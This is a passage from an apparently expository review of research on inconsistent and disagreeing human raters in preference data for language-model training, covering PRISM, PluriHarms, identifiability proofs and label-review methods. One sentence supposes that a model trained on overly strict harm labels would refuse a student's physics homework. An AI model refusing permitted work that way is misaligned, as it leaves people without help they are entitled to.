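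Detecting it requires other methods, such as differential item functioning analysis from educational and psychological testing. This analysis checks whether people from different groups who otherwise respond alike respond differently to a particular item. Researchers can also interview raters about how they understand the criteria.

What a rater means by "helpful" is often hard to separate from what she wants. She may read "helpful" as "supportive" because she wants support from an assistant. If the developer then defines "helpful" as "informative", raters will agree more, but only because the guidelines have removed her preference from the data. A better check would be to drop the word and ask raters which answer they would rather receive. If they still disagree, the meaning of "helpful" wasn't the main cause.

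### Identical answers with different scores

The first experiment uses PRISM, the collection of feedback from 75 countries. Participants talked with language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

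Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where the same person had scored two very similar exchanges. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

This figure probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. A person can score two different answers differently without being inconsistent.

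The same problem seems to affect a larger claim, that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. The paper's appendix reports a similar figure, 55%, for a much bigger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM's raters scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 across the dataset's 8,011 conversations. The bigger pool therefore probably consists largely of different answers to the same prompt, and preference data are meant to record differences between such answers.

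For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the pairs that matched on prompt, answer and model. This left 44 cases, which they sorted into their four types.

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
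| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all labels. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how many of the consistent responses were non-attitudes.

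The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the remaining 18. They take this pattern as evidence that their types capture something real, but they used the content to assign the types, so content and type were likely to be strongly linked anyway.

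Even the "Hello" case may reflect a stable preference. PRISM's raters saw several replies to an opening message at once and may have scored each one against the others. A plain greeting could then score higher next to three poor replies than next to three warmer ones.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time either. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and the rater scored both. In one case the user thanks the model for its advice, and the reply mentions tips on investing money. The same person seems unlikely to have had this exact exchange twice, so the two identical replies, scored 100 and 50, probably appeared side by side. If so, we couldn't use the difference to judge whether her opinion changed from one day to the next. She may have assumed that two answers in a comparison have to differ, or moved the slider carelessly. Kirk and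 colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores, but at least part of a 50-point difference between identical texts isn't a preference.

A change in score also doesn't always change which answer is rejected. If the other reply about Kanye West always scored 30, the neutral reply would win with either 87 or 54. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering the survey questions Converse studied. But choices between two answers can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their choices after three days picked the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

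### Seven pairs of similar prompts

The second experiment tests whether wording affects judgments. It uses a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They judged requests to a model, not its answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in the dataset, which gave them 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (36%), a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. However, the team considers one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven prompt pairs, so raters should score those prompts differently. In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the team counts as correct in its later analysis.

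The three remaining prompt pairs are a better test, because the team judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent. On these, 16.7% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives' education. One rater scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The team treats such large differences as signs of constructed preferences, because raters seem to have reacted to the wording.

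These pairs may not be equivalent, though. One of the software prompts asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps. For a different pair, Ghafouri and colleagues count a stated protective purpose as a reason to rate a request as less harmful, but a rater who applied the same principle to the software prompts would count as inconsistent.

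The way Li and colleagues built PluriHarms adds to this doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 original prompts, with the versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any original. If two similar prompts come from the same original, the language model wrote them to differ in harm, so a rater who scores them differently may have noticed the intended difference.

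Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher. They also ran a survey with reworded prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) shifted by at least 15 points on equivalent versions.

In a better version of the test, several people would confirm that two wordings make the same request before any rater scores them. The test would also include two answers to each request, so researchers could see whether the wording changes which answer raters reject.

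### Removing the less consistent raters

The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues first had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of her scores}}$$

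A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random, which the team treats as a sign of stable preferences. A ratio near 1 suggests weak or missing preferences. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The team concludes that inconsistency pulls the combined labels towards leniency, as well as adding random noise.

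But the ratio measures how much people distinguish between different prompts on the same theme, not whether they give the same item the same score twice. Prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in harm. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about privacy 90 each, and another scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. If random sets of each person's scores have an average variance of 900, the first rater has a ratio of 0 and the second has a ratio of 0.5. The second rater may have read the prompts more carefully. She also has a lower average, 60 instead of 90, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from raters who mark everything on a sensitive theme as harmful.

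To test the effect on labels, the team repeatedly drew five raters and labeled a prompt harmful if a majority of them scored it above the midpoint of the scale. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two numbers, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

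These flips show that the two groups of raters judge differently, but not which group is right. A rater who gives a score of 100 to every prompt that mentions a nuclear reactor is very consistent, but a model trained on her labels might refuse to help a student with physics homework. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that consistency alone doesn't make a label valid. They didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

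### Inattention and richer noise models

People who hold the error view could explain these results by inattention. A rater who doesn't read an answer properly may score it 10 one time and 100 another, and still have a clear preference that she would express if she concentrated. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on the content and wording, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and respond consistently to clear items.

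The first part of this reply is hard to assess because the paper doesn't report an analysis of attention checks. The results by prompt pair give the second part some support. The same raters judged all the prompts, and far fewer contradicted themselves on the Goldman Sachs questions than on the reactor requests. Random clicking throughout should have produced similar rates. But a tired rater might manage the easy items and only skim the technical ones, so inattention could still explain part of the difference.

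Another objection is that better noise models, with separate estimates for each rater and item, could handle all of this, so researchers wouldn't need to ask whether anyone had a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available and often useful. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, they think it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they reply that the four types need different treatments, and that a single noise model doesn't distinguish responses that contain no information from responses that depend on the wording. They also cite the lenient raters as evidence that the noise isn't symmetric, although this evidence relies on the doubtful ratio.

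The objection is fairly strong where raters without a preference choose at random, because their votes cancel out over many labels, but it is weaker where they all use the same shortcut. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the short answer about necklaces and 40% have no preference. If the 40% choose at random, the short answer gets 80% of the votes. If they all pick the long one because it looks like it took more work, the short answer gets only 60%. A noise model would need other information to infer that nobody preferred the long answer.

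Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked an identical two-way question again in the same survey. They doubt that missing preferences or badly worded questions explain most of these changes. They think people choose partly at random even when they know what they want.

In one of their experiments, participants were told that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B a one in four chance. They then voted for four separate offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of participants didn't follow a fixed rule such as this. Some may have split their votes deliberately to spread the risk, so the experiment doesn't prove that the choices were random. But it does make inconsistent choices weaker evidence that a person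 has no preference.

If a rater slightly prefers the short answer but picks it only 70% of the time, excluding her label as a non-attitude, as proposed, would throw away real information. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which they estimate would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. Even 20 repeats can't classify individual raters very reliably. Someone who chooses at random will match her earlier choices on at least 14 of 20 repeats about 6% of the time, and a rater who repeats her choices 70% of the time on average will fall short of 14 about 39% of the time.

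They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without a penalty, so that people with no preference don't have to invent one. In the surveys they cite, adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of responses. If many raters of a disputed pair chose "unsure", the developer would have direct evidence that they had no settled preference, without inferring it from repeated responses.

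## Whether the labels alone can separate error from lasting difference

How a developer should respond to a rejected answer depends on why raters disagreed about the pair. Most developers have only the votes, and collecting more of the same kind doesn't show why raters disagreed. The same split can come from random guessing, from two groups with firm opposing preferences, or from general indifference.

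*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, proves that the labels alone cannot separate error from lasting difference. It shows that to tell them apart, the developer must ask some raters the same question twice and also let raters decline to choose.

### Three quantities behind a vote

Suppose a rater comparing answers A and B can prefer A, prefer B, or have no strict preference, perhaps because she finds them equally good or can't compare them. Her response may change from one occasion to the next, but the chance of each response depends on something stable about her, such as her values or how she understands the task. Let $m$ be her average response over many occasions, counting A as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0. A rater who always prefers A has an $m$ of 1, and one who prefers A three times in four and B otherwise has an $m$ of 0.5.

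Three numbers then describe how a population responds to the pair:

- The average preference, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$ across raters.
- Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency, even if each person often changes her choice. It reaches its maximum of 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The share with no strict preference, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would be 0 if raters were free to give that response.

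A forced choice hides the zeros. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference then toss a fair coin, so A's share of the votes is

$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

This depends on the average preference and nothing else. The other two numbers only have to satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

and the paper's main theorem shows that every combination within these limits is possible. If A gets 75% of the votes, $\mu$ is 0.5, the share with no preference can be anything from 0 to 50%, and lasting disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.75.

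An even split, like the one over the necklaces, leaves the most room:

| What the raters are like | A's share of votes | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with herself | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes a side, but at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

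A developer with one anonymous forced choice per rater sees only the first two columns of figures, which are the same in every row. Any rule for deciding between two of these populations will therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of them. For example, a rule that always declares two camps is right about the second row but wrong about the first. Adding ten thousand raters would only make the estimate of 50% more precise. Data on other pairs don't help unless the developer assumes something about how people's responses to different pairs are related. Because the labels alone can't distinguish these populations, the corrected loss for flipped labels also needs a flip rate from another source.

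The assumption that raters without a preference choose as if by a fair coin is optimistic. If they lean towards one side, the votes give $\mu + c\alpha$ instead of $\mu$, where $c$ runs from −1 (they all pick B) to 1 (they all pick A). A shared shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, would cause such a lean. A developer who doesn't know $c$ can't even recover the average preference.

### Asking the same rater twice

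Repeated questions reveal lasting disagreement because stable differences between people make them disagree with each other more than with themselves. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular rater picks A on any one occasion, including any coin tosses. If she judges the pair twice, her two choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over all raters, with $\bar p$ as the mean of $p$, this is

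$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

Two different raters, picked at random, disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{diff}} = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Since $m = 2p - 1$, the variance of $m$ is four times the variance of $p$. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore leaves

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose different raters disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and a rater who sees it twice disagrees with herself 25% of the time. The difference is 0.15, so lasting disagreement is 0.30. Lasting disagreement accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40, and the other 0.25 comes from raters' inconsistency with themselves.

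These two rates still don't show what the lasting difference consists of. They would fit a population in which 82% prefer A, 18% prefer B, and everyone picks the answer they don't prefer about 15% of the time. They would fit equally well if half the raters picked A almost every time and the other half picked it 45% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. The second population may contain nobody who prefers B, because its lasting difference is mostly between people who have a preference and people who don't.

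A stable response can also be a mistake. A rater who always overlooks the same kind of false claim will reject the same accurate answer twice. Saravanan and colleagues similarly note that $\tau$ includes stable differences in how people interpret the task, as well as in their values. Missing context can add to lasting disagreement if a rater always pictures a hurried shopper, or to her own inconsistency if she pictures a different buyer each time. Repeated ratings therefore separate stable differences from unstable ones, but this doesn't fully separate valid preferences from errors.

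Shared shortcuts can also inflate the estimate of lasting difference. In the earlier case, 60% of raters prefer the short necklace answer, and the 40% with no preference all pick the long one and will pick it again when the comparison is repeated. Different raters then disagree 48% of the time, but every rater repeats her own first choice, so the estimated lasting component is 0.96. The true value is 0.24, because the raters who picked the long answer don't prefer it.

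### What a no-preference option adds

If raters can decline to choose, the share who decline gives $\alpha$, and A's share minus B's gives $\mu$. With 45% for A, 25% for B and 30% declining, $\alpha$ is 0.30 and $\mu$ is 0.20. But one response per rater doesn't show whether that rater would respond the same way again, so lasting disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.66.

Repeated forced choices have the opposite limitation. For the pair with rates of 40% and 25%, $\tau$ is known, but anywhere from none to half of the responses could come from people with no preference. Adding a "no preference" option would help distinguish the two populations that fit those rates. If the people in the second population who choose almost at random have no preference, close to half of all responses would be "no preference". There would be no such responses in the first population, where everyone has a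 preference but sometimes chooses the other answer by mistake.

With both kinds of information, a developer can estimate all three numbers. Saravanan and colleagues then propose a simple rule:

1. If $\alpha$ is above a chosen threshold, ask for more information about the pair, or don't use it yet.
2. If $\alpha$ is low but $\tau$ is above its own threshold, personalize.
3. If both are low, treat the disagreement as noise and remove it ("denoise").

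The steps come in this order because, if many people have no preference, the developer should find out why before deciding whose preferences to follow or correct. On the example pair, with a $\tau$ of 0.30, the developer would personalize if hardly anyone declined and ask more questions if half did.

The thresholds matter a lot. The paper sets both to 0.15 in its tests. If everyone has a firm preference, a minority of just 4% pushes $\tau$ above 0.15, so a developer who used that value would personalize for many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

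A high $\alpha$ can also mean different things, because one "no preference" button covers several situations. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would show how often raters mean each. Repeating a question with the option available would show whether the same people decline to choose each time. This repetition would have been useful in Ma and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, where one of the two researchers called most of the ties.

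The paper tests the rule only on simulated data. The team created 360 pairs, 120 for each of the three actions, and gave all three groups the same set of average preferences so that votes couldn't distinguish them. Each pair had 512 anonymous votes, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 responses with a no-preference option. The votes alone did no better than chance. Adding only the repeated judgments identified the pairs that called for personalizing but missed those on which many raters had no preference. Adding only the no-preference option couldn't separate the pairs that called for personalizing from those that called for denoising. Adding both reliably recovered all three actions. Because the team generated the data from the theorem's own assumptions, the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real raters behave this way.

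### Too few raters and too much memory

Real datasets rarely have close to 512 votes on a pair. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 25%, and a developer collects 100 comparisons between different raters and 100 repeats, all on one pair. The estimated difference of 15 points then has a margin of error of about 13 points. The paper's formal guarantee requires about 27,000 anonymous votes and 6,800 repeats for a 95% chance of choosing the right action on this pair with thresholds of 0.15. Such guarantees are very cautious, but three to five raters are clearly too few to sort individual pairs this way.

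With few votes, the paper's simplest estimate of $\tau$ is also too low on average, by 0.25 for an evenly split pair with four anonymous votes. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected version that removes this bias.

Averaging over many pairs is more practical. The average difference between the two rates is half the average lasting disagreement, even if each pair has only a few judgments. With 2,000 comparisons of each kind, the margin of error falls to about 3 percentage points. A developer could then estimate how much disagreement is lasting across a whole dataset, or among pairs that differ mainly in length. This would also be a more direct way than reading the answers to test the claim that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

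The calculation assumes that the two judgments are independent apart from the rater's stable tendencies, which isn't true when raters remember their first choice. Suppose raters would contradict themselves 25% of the time without memory, but in a quarter of the repeats they remember their first choice and give it again. The measured rate falls to about 19%, and the estimate of $\tau$ rises from 0.30 to 0.43, so some of the noise is counted as firm preference.

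The order of the answers can have the same effect. A rater who tends to click the left answer will look consistent if the answers appear in the same places both times, so the repeat should swap them. A longer wait reduces the influence of memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, and those changes would be counted as inconsistency. A developer could vary the delay and measure how quickly self-agreement falls, but either fading memory or changing opinions could explain a steady fall.

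### Labels linked to the same person

Shirali and colleagues reach a related result from different assumptions. They divide users into types, each with its own scores for the answers, and assume that users are more likely to choose the higher-scored answer when the score gap is larger. They prove that, without information about the raters, no method can learn which ranking of the answers has the highest average score across types. This extends Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier result to any formula in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the score gap.

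A second proof shows that, with anonymous data, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the types differ, as measured by the variance between users in the score gap between two answers. An M-estimator fits a model by minimising an average loss, as most practical training does. A consistent estimate approaches the truth as the data grow.

The minimum remedy is again to know that two labels came from the same person. But Shirali and colleagues don't need her to judge the same pair twice. They collect linked judgments on different pairs and train a model to predict the probability that one person makes a given pair of choices. They then give that model the same pair of answers twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability that she picks A both times, and $J_2$ the probability that she picks A the first time and B the second. The variance in people's chance of picking A is

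$$\text{Var}(p) = J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2$$

For the pair with rates of 40% and 25%, $J_1$ is about 0.599 and $J_2$ is 0.125, so the variance is 0.075, or a quarter of the $\tau$ of 0.30. The two papers therefore measure the same thing on different scales. Shirali and colleagues then convert this variance into score units and use it to correct DPO.

Their version is cheaper, since any dataset that identifies its raters, such as MultiPref, already contains linked judgments. It is also less direct, because the model has to predict how people would answer a repeated question from data that may contain no repeats. Its predictions could be wrong without the data showing it.

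Even much richer data don't remove every difficulty. Suppose a representative of every type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a DPO-style loss can then recover the highest average score, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If one type prefers A by 2 points and another prefers B by 1 point, both pick A 23.7% of the time and both pick B 8.7% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, or $e^{1}$, and the exponent is the sum of the two score gaps, with the gap in B's favor counted as negative ($2 - 1 = 1$). They also prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the answers only through the model's probabilities has to discard the disputed pairs.

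Keeping only unanimous pairs works only if the panel includes a rater of every type, and four raters drawn at random will often all come from the majority. In a test on Anthropic's data with three simulated rater types that cared only about length, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get those labels, the researchers kept redrawing the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which nobody could do with real raters.

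Asking a person to rank more than two answers also links several judgments to that person. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues showed that choices between two answers can mix together groups with different preferences, and the groups can't then be separated without further structure. Saravanan and colleagues add that ranking a larger set of answers can make the groups identifiable in that setting.

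Suppose half of the raters rank three summaries short, medium, long from best to worst, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of summaries then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them medium, short, long and the other half reverse that order. The natural compromise is the medium summary in the first case and the short one in the second. Separate anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, but a full ranking from each rater can. This still assumes that the rankings reflect people's preferences, so the rankings help describe groups once the developer has reason to think those groups exist.

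### Finding groups in an anonymous crowd

Some methods try to recover different preferences from anonymous data. One approach, expectation-maximization, works like Dawid and Skene's method but estimates each rater's preference type instead of her accuracy. Shirali and colleagues note that the types it finds are identifiable only under additional assumptions.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method with an explicit assumption. It uses simulated driving and robot tasks instead of text. Raters compare two recorded behaviours, such as two ways of driving on a highway, where people may care about speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions.

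The method first turns each behaviour into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. One direction might run from slow to fast driving. Kalra and colleagues keep both ends of each direction, since some people may want speed and others caution. They assume that anyone's preferences are roughly a weighted sum of these directions, which must be at right angles to one another.

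This assumption links people's responses across different pairs, which takes the method outside the case that Saravanan and colleagues prove impossible. The assumption isn't always realistic. For example, a weight on a direction from short to long can't represent a preference for medium-length summaries, because it can only favour one of the extremes.

The method also doesn't establish that the crowd contains groups. Let $d$ be the chosen behaviour minus the rejected one, and $\bar d$ its average over the dataset. The analysis uses the matrix

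$$\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}] - \bar d\,\bar d^{\top}$$

Reversing a label turns $d$ into $-d$, which leaves the first term unchanged, so the labels affect the result only through the average difference. That average is close to zero both when two equal camps want opposite things and when everyone guesses. The method would find the same directions in both cases, because the directions describe how the behaviours differ, not whether people disagree about them.

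What the method learns about a particular person comes from the next step, in which a new user answers some comparisons. Each direction gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\text{average of } \log \sigma(w_i \cdot d)\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction and $d$ is now based on this user's own choices. Suppose the only direction is speed, and the user always picks the faster behaviour by a margin of 2. "Faster" then gets a weight of 0.88 and "slower" gets 0.12. If she picks the faster behaviour only half the time, by the same margin, the two weights are equal and cancel out. The method then treats her as indifferent, whether she was guessing or wanted speed in some situations and caution in others.

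Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicts preferences better than an earlier one that requires rater identities. This suggests that a developer can prepare for different users without storing those identities. But the method still needs several labels from each new user, so labels must be linked to a person when the system is used, though not in the training data.

### How often people repeat their choices

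Few studies have measured test-retest agreement on chat answers, and those that have are small. In the most relevant one, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

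| First choice | Same side three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

We would expect 68% agreement if people could pick only between two sides and each chose their preferred answer 80% of the time. That is a fairly clear preference, so the result doesn't suggest that most of these choices were guesses. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may involve ties rather than reversals.

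Stronger preferences seem to be more stable, as one would expect, but the study is too small to establish this. A difference of 15 points between groups of 46 and 29 could easily be chance, especially because only ten people made the judgments. The team considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing its models, so it used only the 291 strong ones and excluded 382 others in which participants had chosen a side. Under the same simple model, 58.6% agreement corresponds to picking the preferred answer about 71% of the time, so the slight preferences probably contained some information.

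*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a related task in which people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay and with the order reversed. Their two ratings matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They were evidently paying attention, because they gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 checks where the two answers were identical. Giving the same rating twice on a five-point scale is a stricter test than picking the same side twice, and rating similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer, but the result shows that attentive people can rate the same pair differently the second time.

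Average preferences across a dataset can be stable even if individual raters' choices aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, repeatedly splits its human judgments into random halves and estimates the average preferences in each. The reliability across halves is 0.975 when the advertising is labeled and 0.966 when it isn't. But if a thousand people each pick A at random 60% of the time, any two large halves will both show a share close to 60%, while the same person choosing twice will give different answers 48% of the time. *LLMAdBench* claims only that the aggregate preference is reproducible.

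The larger body of evidence comes from outside chat data. Jenke and King's figure of 23% for repeated survey questions is close to the 25% in the worked example. In language research, *Consistency is key* by Abercrombie and colleagues (cited in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, 2026) uses raters' agreement with themselves to separate the sources of label variation.

None of these figures can simply be combined with a disagreement rate from another project. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged pairs based on her own questions, so there is no rate of disagreement between raters. Subtracting the 32% of choices that didn't repeat from the 27% disagreement rate for OpenAI's early contractors would make the lasting component negative, which is impossible. Both rates have to come from the same pairs, the same question and the same pool of raters.

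## Whether raters stand by their choices and keep to them across prompts

Researchers have two ways to check whether a lasting disagreement is legitimate, which repeated judgments can't show. They can ask raters for their reasons and have them review the labels later, so that anyone who misread an answer can notice the mistake. They can also check whether a rater's disagreements with the majority follow a pattern across many other prompts. Researchers developed both methods mainly on other kinds of labels and still have little evidence from pairs of chat answers.

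### Reviewing labels a month later

The best-developed review procedure is VariErr ("variation versus error"), from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). It is designed for natural language inference, in which raters judge pairs of sentences.

Four raters, all students of computational linguistics or authors of the paper, labeled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label (follows, contradicts or neither), but had to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error on an item if none of the raters who gave it approved their own explanation.

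In one item, raters read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater said that it follows, and another said that the $5 claim contradicts the text. Both rejected their own explanations on review, so both labels count as errors. The remaining label, "neither", is the best answer because the text gives only the low end of the price. But two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for "contradicts", so whether that label counts as an error depends on whose reviews are used.

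| | Explained labels | Different labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Approved by their author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Approved by at least two of the other three raters | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Raters did not approve 11% of their own explanations, and about 15% of the distinct labels were errors by the paper's definition, so error accounts for part of the disagreement. But after raters withdrew the labels they no longer accepted, an item still had 1.5 different labels on average, which is hard to explain if careful reading leads everyone to the same answer. These rates don't apply to ordinary data, because the team drew its items from cases on which earlier raters had disagreed.

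Approving one's own explanation is also a fairly easy test. Raters approved 89% of their own explanations, but most of the other raters also approved 83%, so many would have passed no matter who wrote them. By comparison, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who had to choose again, repeated only 68% of their choices. Raters also review the explanation rather than the label, so a rater who explained a correct label badly may reject the explanation.

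Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether they could find the errors without asking the raters who had chosen the labels. They ranked the 878 distinct labels by how suspicious each looked and counted the true errors among the top 100. A random 100 would contain about 15.

| Labels ranked by | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| How little a trained classifier believed the label | 24 |
| How few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen it | 35 |
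| How few of the four raters had chosen it | 42 |
| GPT-4's opinion of the explanations | 46 |
| How few approvals it had from the other raters | 47 |

This is a problem for the methods that developers use to remove noise from preference data, which mostly rely on a label's popularity or a classifier's predictions. Unpopular labels were more likely than others to be errors, but the authors stood by 58 of the 100 least popular, so discarding all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than mistakes.

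### Adapting the review to preference pairs

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their procedure to work for other tasks but say they haven't tried it. *EVADE* (2025), a follow-up in which language models write and check the explanations, still uses sentence inference. Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction between error and variation to preference data, where they call telling the two apart "a practical challenge". There doesn't seem to be a published application of the procedure to preference pairs.

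The procedure would need a change, because a reason can make sense without settling which answer is better. Someone who prefers the long answer about necklaces can agree that brevity is a good reason to prefer the short one. A review of preference pairs should therefore ask raters both whether each explanation is a sensible reason and which answer they would choose now.

The raters' replies could help distinguish between some of the explanations for a split. If two raters had skimmed the long answer, they might reread it after seeing a colleague's reason for preferring it, and change sides. If the raters want different things, they would probably accept each other's reasons but keep their own choices. If the prompt left something out, they might say that the choice depends on who is buying the gift, if the form allows that response. For the 10 AM request, nearly everyone who chose the 2 PM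 reply would probably withdraw that choice once someone pointed out the time.

A rater may also change her choice without having made a mistake, because three colleagues disagree with her or because one of them writes well. Hiding the names, as VariErr does, reduces the first kind of pressure but not the second. A developer could test for this by showing some raters only the arguments for the short answer and others only the arguments for the long one. If each group moved towards the answer it had read arguments for, the review would be changing preferences, and the new labels would be no better evidence than the old ones.

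### Reasons for choices that raters never made

A larger problem is that people can explain choices they didn't make, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and most people then justified choosing the face they had rejected.

Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. On four of each person's trials, the page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

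One participant, given a prompt about why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky aside from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate. Across the study, the reasons participants wrote after an unnoticed swap were about as long as their reasons for actual choices and took about as long to write.

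A rater's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of what made her choose an answer. The same caution applies to datasets that collect written reasons, such as HelpSteer3-Preference. The result also suggests that people can make up a reason to fit a choice they have already made, much as language models write a persona to fit a label.

Failing to object to a swap doesn't show that a participant had no preference. Some participants who didn't object gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen. Wu also reports that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and that nine people described it afterwards without having objected to any swap. They may have noticed and not wanted to make a fuss. The page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again. A review that shows both answers side by side would probably catch more swaps.

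VariErr partly guards against this effect because raters don't see which explanations are their own and have no earlier choice to defend. A review of preference pairs could go further by including explanations for choices the rater didn't make. If she approved those as often as her own, her approval would be very weak evidence that she stands by her choices.

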